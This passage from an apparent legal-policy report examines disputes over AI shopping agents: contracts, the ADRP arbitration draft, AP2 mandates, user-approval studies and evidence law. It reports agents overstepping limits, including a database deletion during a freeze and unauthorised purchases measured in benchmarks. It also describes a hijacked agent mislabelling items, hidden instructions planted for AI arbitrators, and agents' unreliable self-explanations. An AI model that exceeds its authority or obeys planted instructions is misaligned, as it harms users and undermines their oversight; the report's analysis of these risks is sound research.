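Businesses can write their own tests into their contracts. Goodwin advises agent providers to specify the types of transaction, amounts, merchants and timing that a user allows, and how much discretion the agent has over anything the user left open. An office that buys toner could attach a schedule that names the cartridge, accepts any substitute the printer's manufacturer approves, lists two merchants and caps delivery at $10. An arbiter could then decide a dispute by checking the purchase against the schedule, without having to work out what "the usual" meant.

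No schedule covers everything, so Goodwin also recommends that the agent ask for approval before it deals with an unusual merchant, spends an atypical amount or uses a new payment method. The contract should define these triggers in terms an arbiter can check, such as "any merchant the office has not used in the past 12 months", because the parties could disagree about what counts as an "unusual merchant".

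Contracts should also give the other side access to the logs. FBT Gibbons advises banks to settle which logs each company must preserve, who bears the loss on a disputed agent purchase, and how the card issuer, acquirer, AI platform and merchant share liability. It also recommends audit rights and indemnities from AI providers, which generally don't have to validate their models as banks do. A useful clause would require the provider to deliver the conversation, the permissions in force and the record of the agent's actions within, say, five business days of a complaint. The four elements that Zhao and colleagues require of an auditable claim (policy, scope, records and decision rule) would make a good template.

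A contract binds only the parties to it, so the merchant that shipped the toner can still rely on apparent authority. Goodwin therefore advises companies to make their customer agreements, merchant terms and chargeback procedures consistent. A card network can do this centrally because it prescribes terms that merchant agreements must contain, but a small firm has to negotiate with one company at a time.

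The parties can also name an arbitrator. JAMS, a large American arbitration provider, published rules for disputes about AI systems in 2024, and parties can adopt them by contract. The rules let experts examine an AI system under secure conditions, which should reassure an AI provider worried about trade secrets. The rules are procedural, so the parties still have to write their own test of whether an agent exceeded its authority.

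The user should agree to arbitration personally. If the agent accepts an arbitration clause at checkout as part of the merchant's terms, the user can object that the agent had no authority to accept the clause either. American courts generally decide such objections themselves, so the parties could end up in court over whether they must arbitrate.

### The Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol

*ADRP* (Stone, 2026) sets out an agreement of this kind in enough detail for a programmer to build it. The draft, dated September 2026, appears in the IETF's document series, but it is an individual submission from B. Stone of SwarmSync.AI and has no standing as a standard. SwarmSync would choose the pool of arbitrators. The first version covers only dealings between American businesses, so it excludes consumers.

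Stone's starting point is that a valid record of an agent's actions doesn't prove that the result satisfied the user. The draft therefore separates "cryptographic" disputes, which software can decide from the records, from "semantic" disputes, which require judgment. Several familiar examples would fall into these classes:

| Dispute | Class | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Shoes for $120 under a signed $100 cap | Cryptographic | Software |
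| An order placed after the user revoked the agent's token | Cryptographic | Software |
| Substitute toner for "the usual" | Semantic | Arbitrators |
| A flight that meets every stated preference but has an unusable connection | Semantic | Arbitrators |

A party might present a complaint about quality as a cryptographic dispute to keep it away from arbitrators. Stone requires software to check whether the evidence fits the claimed class of dispute, and to reclassify or reject the filing if it doesn't.

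Before deploying an agent, the user signs an "arbitration mandate" that specifies the pool of arbitrators, the governing law, the fees and what happens if the arbitrators miss their deadline. It can be linked to AP2's mandates but isn't part of AP2. The user can replace it, but the old version governs transactions already under way. Stone leaves open whether a court would enforce the mandate.

While a dispute is open, the payment stays in escrow. A verifiable random draw selects the arbitrators from the pool, so neither side can pick them. The rules depend on the tier of the transaction:

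| | Middle tier, up to $1,000 | Top tier |
|---|---|---|
| Time to file a dispute | 72 hours | 14 days |
| Filing fee | 10% of the value, from $1 to $100 | 10% of the value, from $50 to $1,000 |
| Arbitrators | AI panel, three of five | Human panel, three of five |
| Time to rule | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to appeal | 12 hours | 48 hours |

An appeal costs one and a half times the original fee and goes to a panel of five, whose ruling is final. The lowest tier, for transactions that complete instantly, allows no disputes.

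In Stone's worked example, a small business asks its agent to book a $250 hotel room in Portland. The business means Portland, Oregon, but the agent books a room in Portland, Maine. The business pays a $25 fee to file a dispute. The panel finds the instruction ambiguous, returns $175 to the business and awards $75 to the hotel's side. The business also forfeits half its fee, so the mistake costs it $87.50.

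Agency law would probably let the hotel keep the full $250, based on actual authority if "Portland" could reasonably mean the one in Maine, and on apparent authority if not. Stone's panel leaves the user better off, but at the expense of a hotel that did nothing wrong. The agent provider pays nothing because only the two businesses can be parties, a gap the draft shares with the card networks' rules.

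Stone expects most transactions never to reach a panel, because silence counts as approval. The sample terms release the money to the seller if the user doesn't object within 72 hours. This is much harsher on the user than ratification, which requires the user to know the material facts. If a hotel's confirmation counts as delivery, a business that books in May for a trip in July could lose its claim before anyone notices that the hotel is in the wrong state. An agent can flag a possible mistake, but the flag expires unless the user acts on it, and an agent that has confused two cities may not detect its mistake. For travel, the objection period should last at least until the user would normally check the booking.

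The draft's table and text conflict on what happens when arbitrators miss their deadline. In the table, the buyer automatically gets a refund. The text requires the arbitration mandate to specify the outcome, and recommends keeping the money in escrow while another panel takes over. Two companies that followed different parts of the draft could pay opposite sides. The text has the better rule, because an automatic refund would reward a buyer who managed to overload the arbitrators.

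Once a panel has ruled, anyone with the file can run software that verifies the signatures, the sequence of records and the arbitrator's authority to sign. The software can't check whether the panel interpreted "Portland" sensibly. Later arbitrators must cite earlier rulings on similar orders or explain why those rulings don't apply, which would gradually give users some idea of how panels read common instructions.

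Stone doesn't claim that software will resolve most disputes. It estimates that existing platforms can automatically resolve at most 60% to 95% of cases, and it attributes about 40% of cases at Kleros, an online arbitration service, to ambiguous specifications. It puts the chance that a typical order would contain good enough criteria at 25% in one estimate and 35% to 45% in another. Those figures are guesses from AI agents in a brainstorming session, and Stone requires a 90-day trial before general release.

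### Consent, small sums and AI arbitrators

Consumers would probably accept an agent provider's dispute terms without reading them. American courts often enforce arbitration clauses anyway if the consumer had fair notice. UK law treats such a clause as unfair to a consumer when the claim is for £5,000 or less, which covers nearly everything a shopping agent is likely to buy. Chargebacks are less of a problem because cardholders who use them can still sue. An agent provider could offer a similar arrangement, in which the user can decide whether to use the agreed forum and the result binds only the provider.

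A provider may also face thousands of similar disputes while each user has one, so it learns which arguments work and can revise its terms accordingly. If it also runs the pool, arbitrators who want more work have a reason to please it. Random selection stops a provider from choosing a friendly arbitrator for one case, but not from filling the pool with friendly arbitrators. Stone acknowledges that a single operator could dominate the pool. In a chargeback, the customer at least has a bank that handles many disputes and wants to keep its customers. Other forums could reduce the provider's advantage by having an independent body run the pool and publish how often each provider wins.

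When the sum is small, the cost of a dispute can matter more than the agreed test. Mastercard's *What's the true cost of a chargeback for businesses?* (2025) puts the average cost to a merchant at $128 in fees and internal work, and the cost to an American financial institution at about $9 to $10. For an $80 bag, the average dispute would cost the shop more than the sale. The Visa guide tells merchants that accepting a dispute they can't remedy may save them time and expense, and a shop might sensibly also accept some disputes it could win.

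Stone's system would be much cheaper. If it applied to the bag, the filing fee would be $8 and the arbitrators would receive 2% of the price, or $1.60. That might be enough for AI arbitrators, but it would be too little for human ones. On a $1,500 dispute, 2% is $30, which wouldn't pay for much of a qualified person's time. Forfeited filing fees could help, but human panels would probably need higher fees or a subsidy.

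An AI panel is well suited to checking an order against a list of criteria. It is riskier when the instruction is vague, because arbitrators that run on the same model as the agent may misread it in the same way, which would make three arbitrators little more reliable than one. Stone recommends a pool of arbitrators from different model providers. A party could also hide instructions to the arbitrators in the documents it submits. The draft does not include this in its list of security risks.

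Users can mark a criterion as requiring human review, but the draft sends the resulting dispute to the middle tier, where the arbitrators are AI models with a "curated checker". Stone doesn't specify whether the checker is a person. The American Arbitration Association was more cautious when it introduced an AI arbitrator in late 2025. It began with construction disputes decided on documents alone, and kept a human arbitrator responsible for reviewing the award. The same safeguard could work for disputes over agents at a tolerable cost if people reviewed only the cases that depend on an ambiguous instruction.

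Visa is piloting a tool that writes merchants' dispute responses with generative AI and predicts their chances of winning. An AI arbitrator may soon be reading arguments that another model wrote to persuade it, so it should give much more weight to the original instruction and order than to those arguments.

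## Whether limits and approvals show what the user wanted

An arbitrator who checks the original instruction may find that it differs from the limits the user signed. People who trust signed records would hold the user to the limits, because the merchant and the wallet relied on them and the user had a chance to read them. Critics reply that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge," as Wagman puts it, because the limits contain only what somebody managed to write in a form that software can test.

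The two sides disagree when the user stated a wish that software can't test, or left out a wish that seemed too obvious to mention. They rarely disagree about whether a $120 purchase broke a $100 cap.

### Balcony seats for $960

AP2's documentation includes a request to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000. An older version asks for seats as close to the stage as possible. Suppose the agent buys a pair of balcony seats for $960 when a pair of floor seats costs $990.

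| Term | Can a program check it? | Balcony seats for $960 |
|---|---|---|
| The right concert and seller | Yes, from the item number and the seller's name | Pass |
| Two tickets | Yes | Pass |
| At most $1,000 | Yes | Pass |
| As soon as they go on sale | Only with a record of when the sale opened | Depends on that record |
| As near the stage as possible | Only with a seating plan and a rule for ranking seats | No standard check |

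AP2 checks items against a list of acceptable item numbers, and the list has no order of preference. If the agent lists both floor and balcony seats, either satisfies the mandate. If it lists only floor seats, the check blocks balcony seats even when the floor is sold out, and the user gets nothing. Someone who asks for seats "as near as possible" would probably accept the balcony in that case.

AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limit, so a developer could write a limit that ranks the sections and requires the best available. The checker would then need to know what was available when the agent bought the tickets. Someone would also have to choose the ranking, and the right order isn't obvious because the front of a balcony can be nearer the stage than the back of the floor.

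An arbiter would also need a copy of the seller's page as the agent saw it, because the mandate records only the order the agent chose. If the ticket page listed the floor seats at $990 before an unstated booking fee, the agent had a decent reason to avoid them. Similarly, *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes an agent that reads everything on a resort's rate page and still can't tell whether a three-night stay fits the budget.

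If $990 was the full price, the agent chose badly. The user asked for the nearest seats under a price limit and never asked to save $30. A person can see this in seconds, but every standard check would approve the purchase. The user's loss is hard to measure because the balcony seats were cheaper than the ones the agent should have bought.

The seller could have prevented the mistake by asking the user to choose. In the older version of the AP2 documentation's example, a seller finds three seating options that fit the user's request. It can ask the user to pick one or sell the cheapest. A seller that prefers to complete the sale without interruption may sell the cheapest, which suits this user badly. In version 0.2, a seller can still bring the user back when it can't evaluate a limit, but it has no reason to when the limit is a plain list of acceptable item numbers.

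### One hour to clear customs

In Goodwin's example, the flight with the one-hour connection met every preference the user had selected. A program could easily have enforced a two-hour minimum, but nobody wrote that rule. Adding it afterwards would not prevent other mistakes, such as booking a connection that requires a transit visa. Goodwin argues that nobody can specify every contingency, and that an agent without human judgment will foreseeably fill some gaps badly. The user could claim that the request implicitly required a usable ticket.

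Courts are used to incomplete instructions. Under English contract law, they imply a term so obvious that both sides would have said "of course" if a bystander had suggested it. Under American sales law, they can supply a reasonable price or delivery time when the parties left it open. Agency law fills gaps through implied authority.

The traveler's contract with the airline is complete because the ticket states both flight times, so contract law probably offers no way out of the booking. The instruction to the agent was incomplete, but a human travel agent who booked that connection without mentioning it would struggle to argue that the client wanted it. The traveler therefore has a better claim against the agent provider, either under agency law or on the basis that the traveler's contract with the provider implied usable bookings. The provider's terms of service may exclude both claims.

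This supports the critics, since neither body of law treats a written instruction as complete. But an implied condition depends on facts the arbiter has to find. If the traveler had made the same one-hour connection six times with only a small bag, the agent's choice would look sensible.

### From a request to signed limits

Under AP2, the shopping agent works out what the user wants, but the specification doesn't say how. The agent drafts the limits, a trusted screen displays them, and the user approves them. The agent must also repeat back what it thinks it should buy. Luitel proposes a similar step in Fortune for the user who wanted to find a shirt but not buy one. The provider would turn that request into limits such as searching for at most 15 minutes, buying nothing, and not giving another agent the power to buy.

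An error can enter at any of these steps. Wagman suggests assigning losses to the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Applied to the concert tickets, that test gives roughly these answers:

| Step | Possible error | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | The user writes $1,000 but means $1,000 per ticket | The user, unless a competent assistant would have asked |
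| The agent interprets it | The agent treats a low price as more important than a near seat | The agent provider |
| The agent drafts the limits | The agent lists floor and balcony seats as equally acceptable | The agent provider |
| The screen displays them | The screen cuts off the part of the list that includes the balcony | The company that runs the screen |
| The user approves | The user overlooks a plain statement that balcony seats are acceptable | The user, for that term |
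| The agent shops | The agent picks the balcony although floor seats are available | The agent provider |
| The seller describes the seats | The seller labels balcony seats as floor seats | The seller |

The display can also mislead a careful user. Each acceptable item in an AP2 mandate has a number and a title. The user will naturally read the title, but the software checks only the number. A faulty or hijacked agent could attach the title "Floor, row 5" to the number of a balcony seat, and the user would approve the item and it would pass the software's check. The company that runs the screen could prevent this by looking up each number in the seller's catalog.

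The most contested question is whether the user's approval should excuse the provider's error in drafting the limits. Approval could reasonably excuse the error if the screen stated the consequence in a short sentence, such as "I may buy balcony seats even if floor seats are available," but it shouldn't if the screen showed 40 seat numbers above an "approve" button. Goodwin advises providers that the record must show what the consumer reviewed and authorized, when, and under what conditions, and that a checkbox or voice prompt is not enough.

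### What people approve

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured how people respond to permission requests. It had 113 American adults from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The requests used plain language and stated any amount or recipient, so jargon doesn't explain the results.

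Participants in one group decided whether to approve each of the 18 actions, spending about eight seconds on each. They approved 40.3% of the requests for actions outside the task. In another group, an AI model approved eight routine actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven outside the task. Participants approved those seven 46.1% of the time. Members of a third group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. When an action that was outside the task came back to them under those rules, they approved it 66.8% of the time.

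The comparison with the third group is weaker than the other results. People in that group saw a request only if they had chosen "ask" for that category, and Yan assigned the last recruits to the group instead of randomizing them.

Some of these approvals were probably sensible. Of the 34 people who were asked to approve each action individually, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travelers would welcome. Excluding that call, the group's approval rate falls to 32%. But 12 of the 34 let the agent read private messages, and 12 let it buy $12 of travel insurance that nobody had requested.

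In a dispute over the insurance, the approval would normally be enough to show actual authority. A user who says yes to a clear request has authorized the purchase, even if the original task didn't include it. The approval wouldn't show that the user had wanted insurance from the start, or that it covered anything that wasn't in the request.

Software developers also approve most requests. In its account of Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic reported that users of the coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts. Careful users would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were sensible, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Yan's rates are more informative because the study fixed in advance which actions went beyond the task. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that how closely practitioners scrutinize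 an agent depends on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action.

An approval request can also fail to show what the user is authorizing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Because all the reports describe failures, they don't show how often approval works.

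None of these studies gave people a faulty restatement of their own request, though this is the kind of error that matters most for signed limits. A provider could test whether users notice such errors by planting a wrong limit in some restatements and counting how many users correct it. Without such evidence, an arbiter should be cautious about assuming that a user who signed a long list of limits would have noticed a mistake in it.

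### How often agents exceed their instructions

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) distinguishes between going beyond what the user requested and ignoring a stated rule, as Replit's agent did when it deleted a database during a freeze. Recent tests suggest that agents follow simple stated limits much more reliably than they infer unstated ones.

In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) tested sixteen models on simulated purchases of clothes and hotel stays. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o through GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 through 3.7, and open models such as Llama 4 and Qwen3. They went ahead with 0.4% of purchases when an item cost 20% more than the user's stated limit, and with 89% when an affordable item was described as a poor match for the user's taste.

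The researchers also asked fifteen people to play the shopper and choose how far the agent could go without checking. The models made between 39% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 87% (Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-Next-80B) of the purchases that those people had not authorized. The prompt encouraged buying by telling the models that the user didn't want unnecessary interruptions. The fifteen people often disagreed with each other, so these figures don't measure violations of an agreed rule. Even when price, returns and product information were all favorable, 37 of 63 judgments were against buying automatically. The results fit the concert example, in which the agent obeys the cap but neglects the preference.

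Newer models follow clear payment rules very well. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested twelve models on 80 tasks that involved buying data within a budget, sometimes from dishonest sellers. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. Across all twelve models, 119 of 960 runs contained such an error.

In most failures, the agent paid twice or paid more than the listed price, which an agent can do without exceeding its budget. When sellers asked for a second payment for the same data, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times. Checking only whether the models stayed under a budget cap would have missed this difference. Chen and colleagues work for a company that sells access to the models, and they ran each task only once per model.

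Office tasks are harder because the limit may be in company records instead of the request. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, describe a supervisor who asks an agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The standing limit is 100,000, but a separate notice lowers it to 50,000. The agent has to find the notice and check whether it has taken effect. They ran 375 such tasks three times on each of twelve models, and paired each prohibited request with a similar one that the records permitted.

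| Model | Took a prohibited action | Failed to complete a permitted task properly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.9% | 15.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.9% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 4 | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.7% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6.2% | 4.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 8.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.9% | 23.3% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 16.8% | 4.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-Evolving | 17.8% | 4.3% |
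| Seed 2.1 Lite | 25.7% | 5.8% |
| Seed 2.1 Turbo | 37.3% | 9.4% |

Small differences in the table mean little, because the scoring software judged only 266 of 284 test cases correctly. The two safest models also left more than a tenth of permitted work undone. In a smaller follow-up, six of the models took restricted actions in 3.5% of runs when the records showed that permission was absent, and in 10.3% when the relevant records were missing. Four privacy tasks accounted for most of the restricted actions taken when records were missing.

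Stating a limit can greatly change what an agent does. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a test that states the permitted scope measures whether an agent can match that text, not whether it can infer the boundary. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that when researchers removed such a statement from the prompt, Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. These were coding tasks, but the finding suggests that stating a limit helps users considerably, even if no program enforces it.

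### Asking at the right moment

Approval of each purchase works best when the screen also shows what the agent passed over. A user may approve "Balcony, $960" but can correct the mistake if the screen adds "floor seats available for $990." Waiting for approval causes delay, which matters when a concert may sell out in minutes. Yan's results also suggest that many people will approve things they didn't ask for, even when the agent asks about every action.

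A scoped batch is one approval that covers several related outcomes. The concertgoer could approve any pair of floor seats up to $1,000 or, if the floor has sold out, any pair in the first five balcony rows. This expresses the preference better than a single list does, and the agent can still buy immediately. For a longer task, a user could approve the flights and hotel together before the agent pays for either. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirmations during a task to a single one at the end.

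Approvals should be grouped by task instead of by broad category. A rule that allows "spending" would cover both the airport ride that Yan's participants had requested and the $25 lounge pass they hadn't. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which may have been a sensible response to such broad categories.

Confirming only unusual actions reduces the number of interruptions. Shimizu and colleagues used a separate model to check whether the product information addressed the user's stated concern before each purchase. The model stopped every purchase for which that information was missing or contradictory. This required 181 confirmations, instead of the 657 needed to confirm every purchase. But the researchers had removed or altered the information themselves, so the problem was unusually clear. The model also checked only that information. It wouldn't have compared balcony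 and floor seats, or flagged a short connection unless the traveler had mentioned one as a concern.

People in Yan's study weren't more careful when they received fewer requests, so when an agent asks matters more than how often it asks. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) offers criteria for judging when to ask, including how reversible the action was, whether the agent disclosed it, and whether the user was present and responsive when the consequences were serious. By these criteria, an agent should ask before buying a nonrefundable flight with a one-hour connection if the traveler is still in the conversation.

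People also differ in what they want an agent to ask about. A simple program from Shimizu and colleagues learned from 30 to 40 of a person's judgments about automatic purchases, then correctly predicted a median of 79% of that person's other decisions. For the one person who judged every case, the program predicted decisions about hotels poorly after learning from decisions about clothes, and vice versa. A provider should ask for such judgments directly instead of inferring them from past clicks. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference.

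The easiest remedy is to keep the user's original wording beside the structured limits, as Luitel's proposal in Fortune does. This doesn't prevent a bad purchase, but it lets an arbiter see where the limits failed to capture the request. With the concert tickets, the arbiter would see "as close to the main stage as possible" next to a list that treats floor and balcony seats as equal. A hash of the wording in the signed mandate would stop the provider from changing it later and wouldn't show the seller how much the user wanted to be near the stage.

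The traveler never mentioned connection times, so the original wording won't settle the flight dispute by itself, but it would show that the traveler hadn't asked for a short connection. The parties also need a rule for when the original wording and the limits conflict. In a dispute with the seller, the limits should usually prevail, because the seller could see and rely on them. In a dispute with the agent provider, the original wording should prevail unless the provider can show that the screen clearly displayed what had changed.

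## Who must prove authority when the records are incomplete

The user's original wording helps only if someone can still produce it when the user complains. Companies delete logs to save money, lose them when they move data between servers, or never record the relevant part.

A court first decides whether it may consider a record at all (admissibility). If it admits the record, it decides how much weight to give it. If the evidence still doesn't settle a fact, the burden of proof determines which party loses.

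Suppose a user tells an agent at 1:50 p.m. to find a used camera for less than $1,500 and to ask before buying it. At 2:20 the agent buys one for $1,400 from a shop that doesn't accept returns. The provider says the user typed "yes, get it" at 2:15, but the user denies it. The user sues the provider for $1,400 and offers to hand over the camera.

### Admitting the log

Suppose first that the provider has a complete log containing the 2:15 message. The Federal Rules of Evidence, which apply in US federal courts and which many states have copied, require the provider to authenticate the log by showing that it is what the provider claims. The standard is low, because the provider needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree.

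Rule 901(b)(9) lets the provider do this by describing the process behind the log and showing that it "produces an accurate result". For example, an engineer could testify that the app copies each message into the log with the time from a synchronized clock. Parties rarely rely on this rule. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, found 19 federal opinions that discussed it between January 2020 and April 2026. The party offering the evidence had used the rule in only two of them. Thirteen mentioned the simpler option of calling a witness who knows what the item is.

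Sending an engineer to court could easily cost more than the camera, but since December 2017 a company has been able to send a signed certificate instead. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, and Rule 902(14) covers copies of data, which a qualified person usually certifies by comparing the copy's hash with the original's. Judicature's *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* presents the rules as a way to settle authenticity before trial. LexBlog describes the waste that prompted them, with one side paying to prepare a witness and the other conceding authenticity at the last minute.

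The certificate has to address the accuracy of the system that collected the data. The Texas Law Review essay describes a Mississippi case in which the court found data from a UPS truck insufficiently certified because the certificates didn't do this. So a provider's certificate should explain how the app records messages and confirm that the file came from its servers. A matching hash proves less, because an exact copy of a false log would also match.

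The hearsay rule, a separate obstacle, generally stops a party from using an out-of-court statement to prove that what it asserts is true. But the rule covers only statements by people, so most courts don't apply it to entries that software writes automatically, such as the time of an order. If the user typed "yes, get it", the provider can use those words against the user as an opposing party's statement. The user can usually introduce their instruction to ask before buying, because they need to prove only that they gave it.

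Rule 803(6), the exception for business records, matters more for notes that people write. If a support worker wrote "customer confirmed by phone" during a call, and the company's staff routinely take such notes, a court can admit the note without the worker's testimony unless the circumstances make it untrustworthy. A timeline that staff assembled after the user complained would be harder to admit because they prepared it for the dispute.

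Arbitrators, card networks and many small claims courts don't strictly apply these rules. They generally look at whatever the parties send and decide what to believe, so in most disputes over purchases, how convincing the evidence is matters more than whether it is admissible.

### Proposed Rule 707

The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has spent three years considering whether AI evidence needs its own rule. Its draft Rule 707 would require AI output to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony when a party offers it without an expert witness and the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony.

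Most of an agent's log would fall outside this rule, because entries such as "order placed at 2:20" are not expert opinions. But suppose the provider had lost part of the log and asked another AI model to examine the rest. If that model concluded that the user had probably approved the purchase, the provider would normally need an expert to explain how the model had reliably reached its conclusion. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that a certificate under Rule 902(13) would not be enough, because it establishes authenticity but not reliability. The draft note also advises courts to consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce the output.

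The rule may never take effect. After the committee published a draft in August 2025, some commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already using AI evidence without experts. The committee revised the draft in May 2026 but decided to consult technologists before publishing it again. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium scheduled for October on whether the rule is necessary.

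The rule could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest, according to the Texas Law Review essay. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) suggests that the wait may show whether the problem is big enough to need a rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The committee is also drafting a rule on fabricated evidence, which it may hold in reserve. The rule could matter to the camera buyer, whose best evidence might be a screenshot of the conversation. To demand an inquiry into the screenshot, the provider would need evidence, not just an allegation, that someone had used generative AI to fabricate it. The buyer would then have to show that the screenshot was more likely than not authentic. The draft doesn't cover screenshots altered with ordinary editing software.

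### The agent's own explanation

Suppose the user asks the agent why it bought the camera, and it replies, "You approved the purchase at 2:15." Like the apology from Replit's coding agent, the reply proves only what the agent generated when asked. It is poor evidence that the user approved the purchase and not much better evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model writes such an explanation afterwards from whatever text it receives. Brömme considers agents' self-reports useful but insufficient, since the agent under investigation is also the one reporting.

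Furman's committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to an AI agent's explanation, because the usual remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and the other side can't cross-examine an AI agent. Roth argues in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* that litigants have too few ways to challenge information whose flaws cross-examination can't expose. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes expanding the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI (Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026). He points out that no evidence rule squarely prevents an ordinary witness from testifying about what ChatGPT concluded.

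Bellin's approach would probably work well in the camera dispute. The provider couldn't use the agent's reply to prove the approval unless an exception applied. If the agent had replied, "I bought it without your permission," the user could argue that this was the provider's own statement, since the provider chose to communicate with customers through the software. That difference is fair because the provider can investigate its own software and the user can't. The admission would still deserve little weight, because models often apologize when a user accuses them, whether or not they made a mistake.

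Text the model generated before the purchase is more useful. If the log contains "no reply yet, but the price may rise, so I'll order it now," the arbiter has good evidence that the agent had not received approval. FBT Gibbons expects the ability to reconstruct an agent's reasoning to be decisive when the parties disagree about whether the agent used judgment beyond its authority. But this reasoning may omit something that influenced the model, and it can't replace evidence of what the user typed.

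An expert could also run the same model many times on the surviving conversation and count how often it buys without approval. If it did so in 1.5% of runs, that would not mean the user is almost certainly wrong, though the provider might argue that it does.

Out of 10,000 such purchases, 150 would lack approval. If all 150 of those users complained, and 1% of the other 9,850 falsely denied approving their purchases, there would be about 98 false complaints, and about 60% of all complaints would be genuine. If the agent's error rate were 0.1%, only about 9% would be genuine. An arbiter can't interpret the agent's error rate without some idea of how often users make false claims.

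### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

A court that admits the log still has to decide how far to trust it. Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly, so a party relying on a computer record doesn't have to prove that the system was reliable unless the other side produces some evidence of a fault. The other side may be unable to do so, because the company that runs the system usually holds the error reports.

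The Post Office kept its branch accounts on Horizon, a system built by Fujitsu. From 1999 it prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters, the people who ran its branches, over shortfalls that Horizon showed. Some went to prison. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with the system. Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

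Lee Castleton's case resembles a dispute over an AI agent more closely, because it was a civil claim. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000 missing from his branch in Bridlington. Castleton, who represented himself at trial, blamed Horizon. In 2007 the judge held that he had to disprove the accounts, because he had signed them and, as the Post Office's agent, had a duty to account to it. He couldn't, and costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him. An agent's duty to keep accounts normally protects the principal from an agent who keeps poor records, but here the principal, the Post Office, controlled the computer system that produced the records.

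*The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published by Bentham's Gaze, notes that the presumption also matters in payment disputes. A user who accuses an agent provider is in much the same position as Castleton, because the provider knows about its software's faults while the user may see only the log. If the provider refuses to disclose its error reports for the day of the disputed action, a court should give the log much less weight.

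The presumption also suits AI agents poorly, because an agent can misread an instruction while all its software runs as designed. A fault can even hide the fact that a record is missing. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes a bug at the UK's court service that lost evidence, overwrote it or made it appear lost.

Reform has been slow. In *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence about the presumption. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which Parliament had repealed in 1999. According to her account in Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), that section required a party relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it was operating properly at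 all material times, and that any faults had not affected its output.

*Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing by the law reform charity JUSTICE, supported admissibility requirements for computer evidence. According to Hansard, Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment in February but raised the issue again in March, this time with a scheme for challenging and testing such evidence.

These proposals concern criminal trials, so they would not help the camera buyer. Applying section 69 to small civil claims would probably go too far, because proving that every server worked properly all afternoon could cost far more than $1,400. Requiring the provider to disclose known faults would be cheaper and would address the Post Office's worst failing.

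### Europe's narrower presumptions

The EU's eIDAS Regulation creates presumptions in favor of some electronic records, but only if they come from "qualified" services, which must meet set standards and are supervised. Each presumption covers a specific property, and the other side can rebut it.

| Qualified service | Legal effect | What remains open in the camera dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature | Whether the limits the user signed matched the request |
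| Seal, which a company applies | The data is presumed unaltered and its stated origin correct | Whether the entry was true when the provider sealed it |
| Timestamp | The date and time are presumed accurate and the data unaltered | Whether the entry was true, and whether other entries are missing |
| Electronic ledger, added in 2024 | The entries are presumed unaltered and in the right order | Whether every message reached the ledger |

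If the provider had obtained a qualified timestamp for its log at 3:00, the user would struggle to argue that the provider invented the 2:15 message after the complaint. The user could still argue that the app had recorded a message they never sent. The timestamp also wouldn't let the provider recover the log if it was later lost.

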